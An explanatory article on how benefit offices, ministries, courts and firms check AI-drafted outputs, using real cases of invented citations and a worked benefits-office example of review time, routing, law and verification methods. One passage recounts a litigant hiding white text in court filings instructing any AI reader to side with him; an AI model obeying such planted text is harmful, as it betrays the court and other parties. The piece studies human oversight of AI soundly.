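# How institutions verify AI outputs, and how verification weakens under pressure

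## What verifying an AI output means

Verifying an AI output means comparing it with something that does not depend on it, such as a source, a recalculation, a test or an outcome. This matters because benefit offices, hospitals, law firms and ministries have begun using first drafts written by generative AI, software that composes text or code on request. These drafts tend to read well whether or not they are correct. Most institutions check a draft before using it, usually by having a person read and approve it. Several official documents from 2025 and 2026 went through such checks and were still published with references to books and articles that did not exist.

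### Invented references in official documents

South Africa's draft National AI Policy has left the fullest public record. Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems in the text. The next day, News24 reported that at least six of the document's 67 references were fictitious, and Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

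People had read this document closely. Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. That feedback concerned the substance, and he conceded that the references got no such attention, in a remark iAfrica used as its headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He had assumed that honest staff would declare any use of AI. According to ITWeb, the department's director-general told Parliament in May that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. She pointed to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish as a possible source of the false references, but would not confirm that they came from it.

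In Australia, the faulty document was itself an assurance report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for people on income support. On 22 August 2025, after the department had received the final report, a journalist passed on an academic's concerns. The report cited two works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. According to letters the department released, Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about its use of AI.

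The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to an Australian Greens press release (2025), the Finance Department told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract. A department spokesperson also confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections changed none of its findings or recommendations. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists a further corrected version, dated 3 February 2026.

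In the American case, nobody has established that AI was involved. In 2026 the US health department issued new conditions for its teen pregnancy prevention grants, including a duty to promote "body literacy", and its funding notices cited seven articles on the subject. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations that sued, looked up all seven and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be made up, and three resembled articles in different journals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) quoted her declaration in its opinion of 19 August. It wrote that the studies "appear" either not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, which it called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but it made no finding about how the notices were written. The health department did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay (2026).

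Besides the footnotes, the court faulted undefined terms, a lack of evidence for the abstinence requirement and a change of policy that the department had not acknowledged. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, blocked the new policy in part and only until a final ruling. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) points out that, by statute, most of the programme's money goes to approaches that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. The references therefore mattered, because the notices cited the articles in support of a new requirement.

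Similar reports have come from elsewhere:

- **ENISA**, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a threat report in which 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect by one count, according to George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. The agency later issued a revised version. iAfrica reports that ENISA admitted to AI-invented sources in two of its 2025 reports.
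- **KPMG**, another large consultancy, withdrew a report on the merits of AI from some websites after the research group GPTZero found false case studies in it, including one about the Swiss bank UBS. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* relays this from the Financial Times, and notes that in the same week a Mississippi judge had to pause a case because lawyers on both sides had used AI to prepare filings.
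- **South Africa's home affairs department** found AI-invented references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration that Cabinet had also approved. TechCentral (2026) reports that it suspended two officials, days before the communications department did the same.

These cases cannot show how common the fault is. In nearly all of them, the errors were found by an outsider, such as a campaign group, an academic, opposing counsel or a university team. When an office's own reviewer spots an invented reference, the reviewer deletes it and the error is never made public, so the public record consists almost entirely of failures. The shares of bad references, about 9% in the South African draft and 5% in the ENISA report, come from documents that were already under suspicion. The cases are more useful for finding where verification failed, because an outsider can use the South African and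 Australian files to trace who handled a document at each stage.

### From the draft to the person who answers for it

An AI output that affects anyone passes through four stages. A system produces a draft, someone checks it, an official or a body makes a decision based on it, and someone answers for the result. In South Africa, officials drafted a text with some help from ChatGPT, the department and the minister's office checked it, and Cabinet approved it for publication. The minister, Malatsi, then answered for it in Parliament, where he said his department had learned of the invented references only through the press, as iAfrica reported. Committee members asked whether the two suspended officials were scapegoats for a wider lack of oversight. Malatsi conceded that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people.

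In the Australian case, Deloitte drafted the report and vouched for its quality, and the department published it. Neither looked up the works by Crawford, or at least neither acted on what a search would have shown. Deloitte gave a partial refund, and the department had to explain to senators why it still stood by the findings.

Malatsi concluded that AI needs "vigilant human oversight". Human oversight means that a person can understand, correct, reject or stop what an AI system produces, but the power to stop a document is of little use to someone who doesn't know it is wrong. His department already had much of this oversight. The minister could have sent the draft back, and Cabinet could have refused it. They had no reason to, because nobody had told them which passages a chatbot had written or edited, and nobody had checked the references.

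Automation bias is a poor explanation for the South African lapse because, by the minister's account, his office did not know that a machine had been used. Experiments with human reviewers have measured this bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. The minister's office was trusting colleagues, as offices have long done, and honest colleagues had seldom made this kind of error. A civil servant may get a page number wrong, but inventing a journal article, with a plausible author and a volume number, used to take deliberate fraud.

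### Review and verification

The word "check" can mean review or verification. Review is reading an output and judging whether it looks right. Verification requires comparing the output with something outside it, which a reviewer may or may not do. Someone reviewing a bibliography sees that the authors work in the field, the journals exist and the dates are sensible, while someone verifying it looks for each article in the journal's table of contents. The invented South African references named real journals, according to TechCentral, so they would have looked right to a reviewer, but a search of those journals would not have found the articles.

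Rochia (2026), in *Don't Trust. Verify*, defines verification differently. Rochia, a former compliance officer who now runs a company called QuietSystems, agrees that review tests plausibility and that fluent text read under time pressure will usually seem plausible. But he defines verification as examining the process behind an output: its inputs, its assumptions, the alternatives considered and the limits that a vendor has built into the model. An institution that has to defend its reasoning to a regulator may well need all of that. The definition is too demanding for general use because, as Rochia says, most AI systems do not expose these things. Examining the process can also miss an error, since a process that looks sound may still produce a false citation. A library catalogue can show that a cited book does not exist, regardless of how the model produced the title.

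Disclosure cannot replace verification. Malatsi's rule is that relying on AI is unethical only when the author fails to declare it. A declaration helps by telling a reviewer where to look, but it works only if the drafter is honest and knows where each passage came from. If the false references did arrive in a translated Chilean document, the South African drafters might have declared every use of ChatGPT and still passed them on. A search for each title would have found the false references wherever they came from. In the case of the American notices, Talmor's search showed what was wrong with the citations without settling who or what had written them.

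Confirming that a cited source exists does not establish that it supports the claim. The journalist's query to the Australian department also listed a real article by Terry Carney that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title. According to the query, the report used the article to justify design principles for the compliance system, although Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Crosscheck describes a similar mismatch in the American notices, where the real article closest to one citation about adolescents' sexual decisions was a study of infection rates among adults with multiple partners. To catch such errors, someone has to open the source and read it. This takes far longer than confirming that the source exists, which is a problem for any institution that handles more than a few documents.

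### A benefits office as a worked example

An imaginary benefits office uses AI to help decide claims. Every working day the system drafts 1,000 decisions, each granting, changing or refusing a payment. The office's error rate is the share of AI outputs that contain an error serious enough to matter to the decision. A misread income figure that cuts someone's payment counts, but a misspelt street name doesn't. The error rate is 4%, so on an average day 40 of the 1,000 drafts contain a serious error.

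Twenty reviewers working seven hours each have 8,400 minutes a day for checking. The standard check takes eight minutes, so 1,000 drafts need 8,000 minutes. Each reviewer checks 50 drafts and has 20 minutes left, which is enough for a short break or one awkward case but very little else.

The detection rate is the share of erroneous outputs that the check catches. In this office it depends on the number of minutes, t, that a reviewer spends on a file:

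detection rate = 1 − e^(−0.15t)

Here e is the mathematical constant, roughly 2.718. The formula says that each further minute finds about 14% of the errors still undiscovered. The first minute therefore turns up between five and six of the day's 40 errors, and the eighth adds about two. At eight minutes the detection rate is about 70%, so the reviewers catch 28 errors and miss the other 30%. An error that passes the check and enters the decision is an escaped error, and the office has

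1,000 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 12 escaped errors a day.

If reviewers correct every error they catch, the check reduces the share of wrong decisions from 4% to 1.2%. Over a year of 250 working days, 3,000 wrong decisions still go out with a reviewer's approval.

All of these figures are made up, and the curve makes review look more effective than it is because it assumes that a reviewer with enough time will find every error. That assumption is reasonable only when the reviewer has something to compare the draft with, such as a payslip in the claimant's file. Without the payslip, a reviewer can't tell a wrong income figure from a right one, however long they spend on it. The example also leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer wrongly sends back a correct draft. These take up time and delay payments.

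Even in the simple version, the office's managers cannot see the 12 missed errors, because their records show only the 28 corrections made each day. Those records fit 40 errors with a detection rate of 70% and 93 errors with a detection rate of 30% equally well. In the second case, the office issues 65 wrong decisions every day.

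## Where the check sits: which outputs are checked, by whom and with what power

The benefits office spends eight minutes checking each draft, finishes the check before sending the decision, and shows the reviewer the AI's answer from the start. Its managers could have chosen differently on each point. With the same 20 reviewers and the same detection curve, the alternatives below let through between 9 and 30 wrong decisions a day.

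### Every draft, a sample or a selection

Suppose the office spent its usual 8,000 minutes checking a random quarter of its drafts. Each of the 250 drafts would get 32 minutes, enough on the office's curve to find 99% of the errors in them. But those drafts would contain only about 10 of the day's 40 errors, and the other 30 or so would go out in drafts nobody had checked. Checking a random sample is therefore a poor way to stop errors, though it gives the office a good estimate of its error rate, which it can't get from its correction records.

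Routing means using something known about a draft in advance to decide whether to check it and for how long. The office might route by stakes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 drafts refuse or cut a payment, the other 800 grant or continue one, and 4% of each group contain a serious error. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each refusal or cut and 5 minutes on each of the others, the total review time is still 8,000 minutes. Escaped errors fall from 2.4 to 0.4 a day among the refusals and cuts but rise from 9.6 to 15.1 among the other drafts, so the overall number rises from 12 to about 15.5.

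The office has prevented two mistaken refusals by accepting five and a half mistaken awards. This is worthwhile only if a mistaken refusal does nearly three times as much harm as a mistaken award, which it may well do if the claimant then can't pay the rent. The type of decision is only a rough guide to harm, though, because a draft that grants a payment can also set it far too low.

Decisions that are hard to undo deserve the longer check even when the sums are small. An office that discovers an overpayment in March can stop it in April, although recovering the money may cause hardship. But if a family loses its flat while waiting for an appeal, winning the appeal does not get the flat back.

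Many AI systems can also attach a confidence score to an output, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer. The office could send its reviewers only the drafts with the lowest scores. Suppose the score is informative enough that the 250 lowest-scoring drafts contain 24 of the 40 errors. With 32 minutes for each draft, reviewers catch practically all 24. The other 16 errors are in the 750 drafts that nobody reviews, so spending more time on the first 250 won't catch them.

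Those 16 errors could occur even if the score is accurate. If the system gives each of the 750 drafts a confidence of 98%, and 98% of them are correct, 15 are still wrong. Real scores can be less accurate, because the same model produces both the score and the draft from the same material. If the software misreads a clearly printed income of 1,350 as 1,850, every later step will be consistent with the wrong figure, and nothing in the calculation will lower the score. The score may also fail to reflect a payslip that nobody uploaded.

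Confidence is more useful for deciding how long to spend on a draft than for deciding whether to open it:

| How reviewers spend 8,000 minutes | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes on every draft | 28 | 12 |
| 32 minutes on a random quarter | 10 | 30 |
| 32 minutes on the least confident quarter | 24 | 16 |
| 14 minutes on the least confident quarter, 6 on the rest | 31 | 9 |

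Splitting the time also limits how many errors get through if the confidence score turns out not to predict them. If the least confident quarter held 10 errors, the number expected by chance, the 14-and-6 split would let through about 13 errors a day, while checking that quarter alone would let through 30.

### Before or after the decision takes effect

Checking afterwards suits decisions that an office can reverse. The benefits office could pay awards on the day they are drafted and check them within the week, but hold refusals until a reviewer had checked them. Most claimants would get their money sooner, but the office would have to seek repayment from some who were paid in error.

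The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a stricter view of such late checks. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the version of the EU's data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit. According to the draft, a human must be involved before an organisation applies a decision to a person, while the reviewer can still change it. Ad hoc spot-checks are not enough either, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Under that reading, the 750 drafts that nobody opens in the confidence example would legally be automated decisions, regardless of how the other 250 were handled.

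Checking an output before it is sent can still fail if someone sends the wrong version. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected one. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. In the benefits office, the payment system would release only the text and amount that the reviewer had approved.

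### What the reviewer needs

American bank supervisors call a check with real force "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the people who carry it out need the expertise to be critical, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Under the ICO draft, reviewers of individual decisions should similarly have the authority to alter the decision, be trained in the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the case. Neither list includes time for the review, although Hopkins notes that UK government guidance does.

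Reviewers with the power to overrule a draft can still lack the time to do so. The office's 20 reviewers catch 28 errors a day, an average of 1.4 each. If correcting an error takes 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to recalculate the award and redraft the letter, each reviewer needs 21 minutes a day for corrections and has only 20 to spare. Reviewers would have time to find the errors but not quite enough to fix them all, which would give them a reason to let a draft stand when in doubt.

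Reviewers also have to see everything the system processed. In a Connecticut case that Hopkins recounts, a man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings, most of it instructing any AI that read them to agree with him. The text had no effect because the court was not using AI to decide the filing. A claimant could hide text the same way in a letter to the benefits office, and a reviewer looking at the page would see an ordinary letter.

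Checks also differ in whether the reviewer reaches a judgment before seeing the AI's. Under full re-performance, the reviewer works out the award from the file and records it before the screen shows the AI's draft. If the two agree, that is some evidence that the award is correct, since neither result influenced the other. But this takes most of the time that the drafting system was supposed to save. In a quicker version, the reviewer enters only the income figure from the payslip before the draft opens, and software compares it with the figure in the draft. This would catch a misread payslip but miss a misapplied rule.

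A ready answer changes how people look at a case. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which using systems that gave direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors.

### How a form can favour acceptance

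The remaining choice is what the reviewer has to write down. The Home office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends next steps in immigration enforcement, such as preparing a person's removal from the country. IPIC is much simpler than a generative model. It includes or excludes cases by fixed rules and was not trained on data. But caseworkers respond to its recommendations through a form that could be used with any system. The campaign group Privacy International obtained partly redacted training manuals for the form through a freedom of information request.

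Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint about this and a second tool, describes the manuals. Caseworkers give no explanation when they accept a recommendation, but when they reject one they must give a reason, in most versions by picking it from a drop-down menu, and make sure that IPIC does not recommend the same action for the same person again. In several versions they have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. One manual tells them to reverse an acceptance only if someone has made a mistake, but does not restrict reversing a rejection in this way.

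The manuals differ in how much guidance they give caseworkers on how to review. The manual for removals directs them to information on barriers to removal, family status and vulnerability, and to the department's main case databases. The manual for cases where an application to the EU Settlement Scheme failed has no guidance on what to consider when first deciding. It tells caseworkers to review the data only when they want to change a decision already made. Privacy International calls such features "design nudges" towards acceptance with little scrutiny.

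The Home Office has a reasonable explanation for the lopsided form. According to the manuals, reasons for rejection help staff find faults in the rules or the data. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over how much of the IPIC material the department could withhold, records the department's claims that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, sets no targets for acceptance or rejection, and tests a random sample from the rules every year. The department adds that accepting a recommendation triggers nothing by itself, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system.

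Privacy International disputes that last point and writes that accepting a recommendation results in action, but its own account is mixed. For digital reporting, which lets people on immigration bail report remotely, it quotes a manual that still requires the caseworker to set the person up by hand. For failed settlement cases, it writes that action follows as soon as the next weekly batch of recommendations arrives. Whether acceptance alone leads to action may therefore differ between versions of the tool. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was ruling on secrecy and did not test how caseworkers behave.

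The form makes acceptance quicker than rejection. Showing that this changes decisions would require knowing the acceptance rates and reviewing a sample of accepted cases. The Home Office collects a reason when a caseworker disagrees with the tool but not when a caseworker agrees, so careful and careless acceptances look the same in its records.

The ICO draft advises organisations to record how the human took part in a decision. If reviewers had to comment on every acceptance, they would probably write the same few words each time. A requirement to copy a figure from the source document, as in the payslip example, is harder to satisfy out of habit and gives an auditor something to check.

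### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits count as high-risk.

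These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers uses such as benefits, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's rule on automation bias will achieve much. The rule requires providers, the firms that make the systems, to enable awareness of the bias, but does too little about design and working context, which cause it. For example, the maker of the benefits system can put a warning on the screen, but the office sets the reviewer's time and workload, in this case eight minutes and 50 files.

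Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by law. The word "solely" seems to make the article easy to avoid, since any human signature would take a decision outside it.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had supplied a bank with a score for a loan applicant, and the bank then refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a claimant could argue that an AI's draft was the real decision if the office's reviewers approve nearly everything.

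On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in UK law. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime based on safeguards. Those safeguards let people obtain information about the decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits.

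The safeguards apply only where a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO draft requires reviewers to meet its criteria for every decision they make about a person, and it treats a benefit award calculated without such involvement as a solely automated decision. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement the requirement inconsistently. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will feed into a statutory code on AI. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still describes that code as forthcoming.

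In the United States, banking has the most developed system of checking, but the rules have become looser. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, which defines effective challenge. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. It concentrates on testing models, usually before first use, and on comparing their outputs with what later happened, and it does not require anyone to approve each output.

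SR 26-2 also excludes simple rule-based software, as well as generative and agentic AI (software that carries out tasks by itself), which it treats as too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a chatbot to draft its lending decisions would get no specific direction from the guidance, beyond a reminder that the bank's general risk management should cover such tools. KPMG (2026) expects the agencies to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones.

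### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad outputs and are often wrong when they overrule the system. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems by assuming that people can provide it. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend by pointing to the official who signs off each case, and then let that official take the blame when something goes wrong.

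The first claim holds more for some tasks than for others. Much of the research behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the reviewer has nothing to compare the score with. A benefits reviewer who has a payslip can check the output against it, but needs time and a reason to do so, and the rules described above do little to ensure either.

Under both European and British law, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a human plays a real part in it. An institution therefore gains from describing its reviewers as decisive, however good those reviewers are. When Privacy International sought details of the Home Office's IPIC tool, the Home Office answered that the final decision always rests with the caseworker, and the Information Commissioner's Office accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. That answer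 may be correct, but nobody had to produce a figure for how often caseworkers catch a bad recommendation.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Others agree with much of the diagnosis but would rather repair oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier want the AI Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and want organisations that use AI to be held accountable alongside those that make it. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and whether they can use their override rights in practice. Hopkins would ask for proof that reviewers catch realistic errors under their actual working conditions.

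Like Green's, these proposals all require evidence that oversight works, rather than the mere presence of a human. They differ over what should happen when the evidence is bad. Green argues that an agency that cannot show working oversight should not use the algorithm, while the others mostly describe how to improve the check. Requiring evidence also has a practical weakness, because a laboratory result from one task is a poor guide to an office with different files and deadlines. Each institution would have to produce its own figures.

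## Methods for checking an output against evidence

A reviewer who has the time and authority to change a draft still needs a way to find out whether it is wrong. Several methods exist, and each catches different errors. Suppose the benefits office's system drafts this refusal for a woman who has applied for a monthly housing supplement:

> Your income is 1,850 a month. Under regulation 12, we reduce the maximum award of 800 by half of your income above 400, which comes to 775. This leaves 25. Under regulation 51, we do not pay awards below 100, so we have refused your claim.

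The draft contains four errors. The office's regulations stop at number 48, and the minimum payment is in regulation 15. The woman's income on her payslip is 1,350. Half of 1,450 is 725, not 775. Finally, under regulation 40 the office must ignore the first 300 of a claimant's income if she cares for a disabled relative, and according to a letter in the file, this woman looks after her disabled mother.

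| Errors corrected | Monthly entitlement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | Refuse |
| Arithmetic | 75 | Refuse |
| Arithmetic and income | 325 | Pay |
| Arithmetic, income and carer's exception | 475 | Pay |

The false citation doesn't change any of these figures, but if the woman wanted to appeal, she would be looking for a rule that doesn't exist. A reviewer who corrected the arithmetic and the income would turn a refusal into an award of 325 and could reasonably think the check had worked, but the woman would still lose 150 a month.

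### Tracing claims to their sources

In source tracing, the reviewer looks up the source for each claim in the draft and checks that the source exists, contains the claim, and supports the conclusion. The reviewer then lists which claims passed and which failed.

A reviewer who looks for regulation 51 will find that it does not exist. The payslip exists, but opening it reveals a different income from the one stated in the output. Regulation 12 exists and contains the formula, but reading it alone may not settle whether it justifies this refusal, because another provision could change the calculation for this claimant.

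According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026), a reviewer checking whether a scientific paper's sources support its conclusions has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and judge whether the evidence is strong enough. This is slow because ordinary prose seldom shows which claim depends on which evidence, so every later reader has to reconstruct those links. An appeal officer who picks up a refusal letter six months later faces the same task, although the letter is much shorter than a scientific paper.

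Source tracing misses the faulty subtraction, because the draft cites no source for it. It also misses problems with the source, such as a payslip from a job the claimant has since left. Because it starts with the claims in the draft, it gives the reviewer no reason to look up regulation 40.

### Recalculating the award and deciding the claim again

Recalculation means applying the formula again and comparing the result with the one in the draft. If the reviewer uses the draft's figures, the answer is 75 instead of 25, which reveals the arithmetic error but doesn't change the refusal. If the reviewer starts from the payslip, the answer is 325. Ordinary software can do the calculation instantly, but someone has to enter the income from the original document, because a calculator that takes its input from the AI's draft will repeat the misreading.

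Recalculation cannot catch an error in the formula. If the calculator applies regulation 12 without accounting for caring responsibilities, it will produce the same 325 every time.

Full re-performance, in which a caseworker decides the claim before seeing the AI's draft, would expose the misread payslip and the arithmetic error. It would also expose the missing exception if the caseworker reads the letter and knows regulation 40. It is a poor test of citations, because two people can reach the same award for different reasons.

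Re-performance helps only if someone returns to the file to settle each disagreement between the caseworker and the AI. Suppose caseworkers who start from scratch get 5% of claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In a day's 1,000 claims, the AI is wrong on 40 and the caseworkers on 50, with about two claims in both groups. The results would differ on roughly 88 claims, and the AI's draft would be correct in 48 of those. An office that always took the caseworker's answer would issue 50 wrong decisions a day, compared with 40 if it sent out the AI's drafts unchecked.

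Agreement can mislead as well. If the office's training manual leaves out regulation 40, and the firm that built the AI system relied on the same manual, the caseworker and the system will agree on 325. These are correlated errors, which two checkers tend to make or miss on the same cases.

### Finding what the draft leaves out

The missing exception is the hardest of the four errors to find because every statement in the letter could be true even though the exception is left out. Once a reviewer has corrected the other three errors, the letter cites a regulation that exists (regulation 12), gives the correct income of 1,350 and reaches the correct sum of 325, but it still omits the exception. Ma observes that a verifier, human or AI, "cannot easily check what the artifact has not recorded".

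To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the rules or the file and work towards the draft. Financial auditors routinely work in both directions. They trace an entry in the accounts back to an invoice to confirm that a sale took place, and trace invoices forward to the accounts to find unrecorded sales.

The office could use the rules to list every exception that might change an award, then require each draft to state whether each exception applies and on what evidence. In this draft, the entry for carers might read "does not apply: no evidence of caring in the file". A reviewer who opened the file would find the letter and see that the entry is false. The list makes the omission detectable by source tracing because the draft now contains a statement to check.

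Ma proposes something similar for research, a "blueprint" that would accompany each paper and record its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate, linked entries. The author would write the blueprint once, so that each reader would not have to reconstruct the argument. Ma has built a prototype, and acknowledges that a good blueprint takes expert judgment and would differ between fields. Benefit rules should be easier to break down than a scientific argument, because the law already lists most of the exceptions in numbered paragraphs.

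The list has to come from the regulations, because a drafting model that left out regulation 40 when writing the refusal could leave it out again when listing the exceptions. Someone also has to update the list when the law changes. Most claimants qualify for none of the exceptions, so reviewers will see the same 12 negative answers in file after file and may stop reading them. The office could display only the exceptions that seem relevant from a search of the file, but a search for the word "carer" would miss a letter in which the woman writes that she takes her mother to dialysis three times a week.

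The reviewer starts from the file and looks for documents that the draft did not use. Suppose the file contains nine documents and the draft relies only on the application form, the payslip and the tenancy agreement. The reviewer reads the other six and considers whether anything in them would change the award. This can turn up facts that nobody had thought to put on a list. The reviewer still has to know the rules, because only someone who remembers that carers get an exception will see that a sentence about dialysis appointments matters.

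Neither approach can find a fact that is missing from the file. If the woman never mentioned her mother, only she can supply that fact. The office could ask about caring responsibilities on the application form. It could also add a line to the decision letter: "We have not treated you as a carer. Tell us if you look after a disabled relative." This takes the office little work and consults the person who knows the facts best. But some claimants will not read the letter closely or will be afraid to challenge it, so it works better as an addition to the office's own check than as a replacement.

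Omissions that are invisible in individual files can also show up in totals. Suppose that before the office introduced AI, its caseworkers applied the carer's exception to about 30 in every 1,000 claims. If the AI applies it to only 10 of each day's 1,000 claims, and the mix of claimants has not changed, the drafts are probably missing around 20 carers a day. Managers can't identify the 20 files from this comparison, but they can see which rule to investigate. The estimate assumes that the caseworkers applied the exception correctly, and if they often overlooked it too, the true number of missed carers is higher.

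### Known answers and later outcomes

Some methods test the system rather than a particular draft. In a known-answer test, the office runs the system on claims for which experienced staff have already established the correct decision, and compares its answers with theirs. This produces an error rate, ideally broken down by type of claim. The office can repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model or Parliament changes the rules.

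The choice of test cases matters more than the number. If 3% of claimants are carers, a random set of 100 old claims will contain three carers on average, and about one set in 20 will contain none. A system that never applied regulation 40 could still score 97%. A better test would include a pair of claims for every exception, identical apart from the fact that triggers it. With this woman's payslip, the award should be 325 without the letter about her mother and 475 with it. If the system produces 325 both times, it is not applying the exception.

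Known-answer tests miss situations that nobody thought to include, and any mistakes in the official answers make the scores less accurate. A system can also score misleadingly well if its supplier has trained it on the same cases, so the office should keep its test claims private. Even a very good score doesn't show whether a particular refusal is correct.

Outcome comparison checks a decision against what happens afterwards. The office might examine the decisions that claimants overturned on appeal, or compare its awards with tax records at the end of the year. Those records would show that the woman had earned 1,350 a month. The method's main advantage is that it can expose errors nobody anticipated, since it doesn't depend on a list of things to look for.

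Appeals provide late and incomplete evidence of errors. A claimant who receives 325 and has never heard of the carer's exception has no reason to appeal, so her case would count as a success. A claimant may also win an appeal because she produced a new document, even though the original decision was reasonable on the evidence then in the file. An office can therefore use appeal results to decide where to look for errors, but can get only a rough idea of how many it makes.

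### Formal proof

Mathematicians can use a computer to check an entire proof. They write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The checker rejects the proof if a necessary step is missing or doesn't follow. Lean's keyword "sorry", however, lets an author leave a step for later, so anyone relying on a proof has to confirm that the finished version doesn't use it.

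OpenAI provided a large test of this method on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of those without one might contain errors.

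OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, would not have accepted a proof that relied on the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

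According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of the results, which lack a Lean proof.

Even the results with a Lean proof need a human reader, because a proof checker verifies only the formal statement, and a person must judge whether that statement matches the original problem. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that every claimant with an income below 400 receives the full 800, but defines "claimant" in a way that leaves out people with children. A valid proof would establish nothing about families. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. They also report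 that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The checker would accept a valid proof of either, so a reader has to check how much of the original problem each proof covers.

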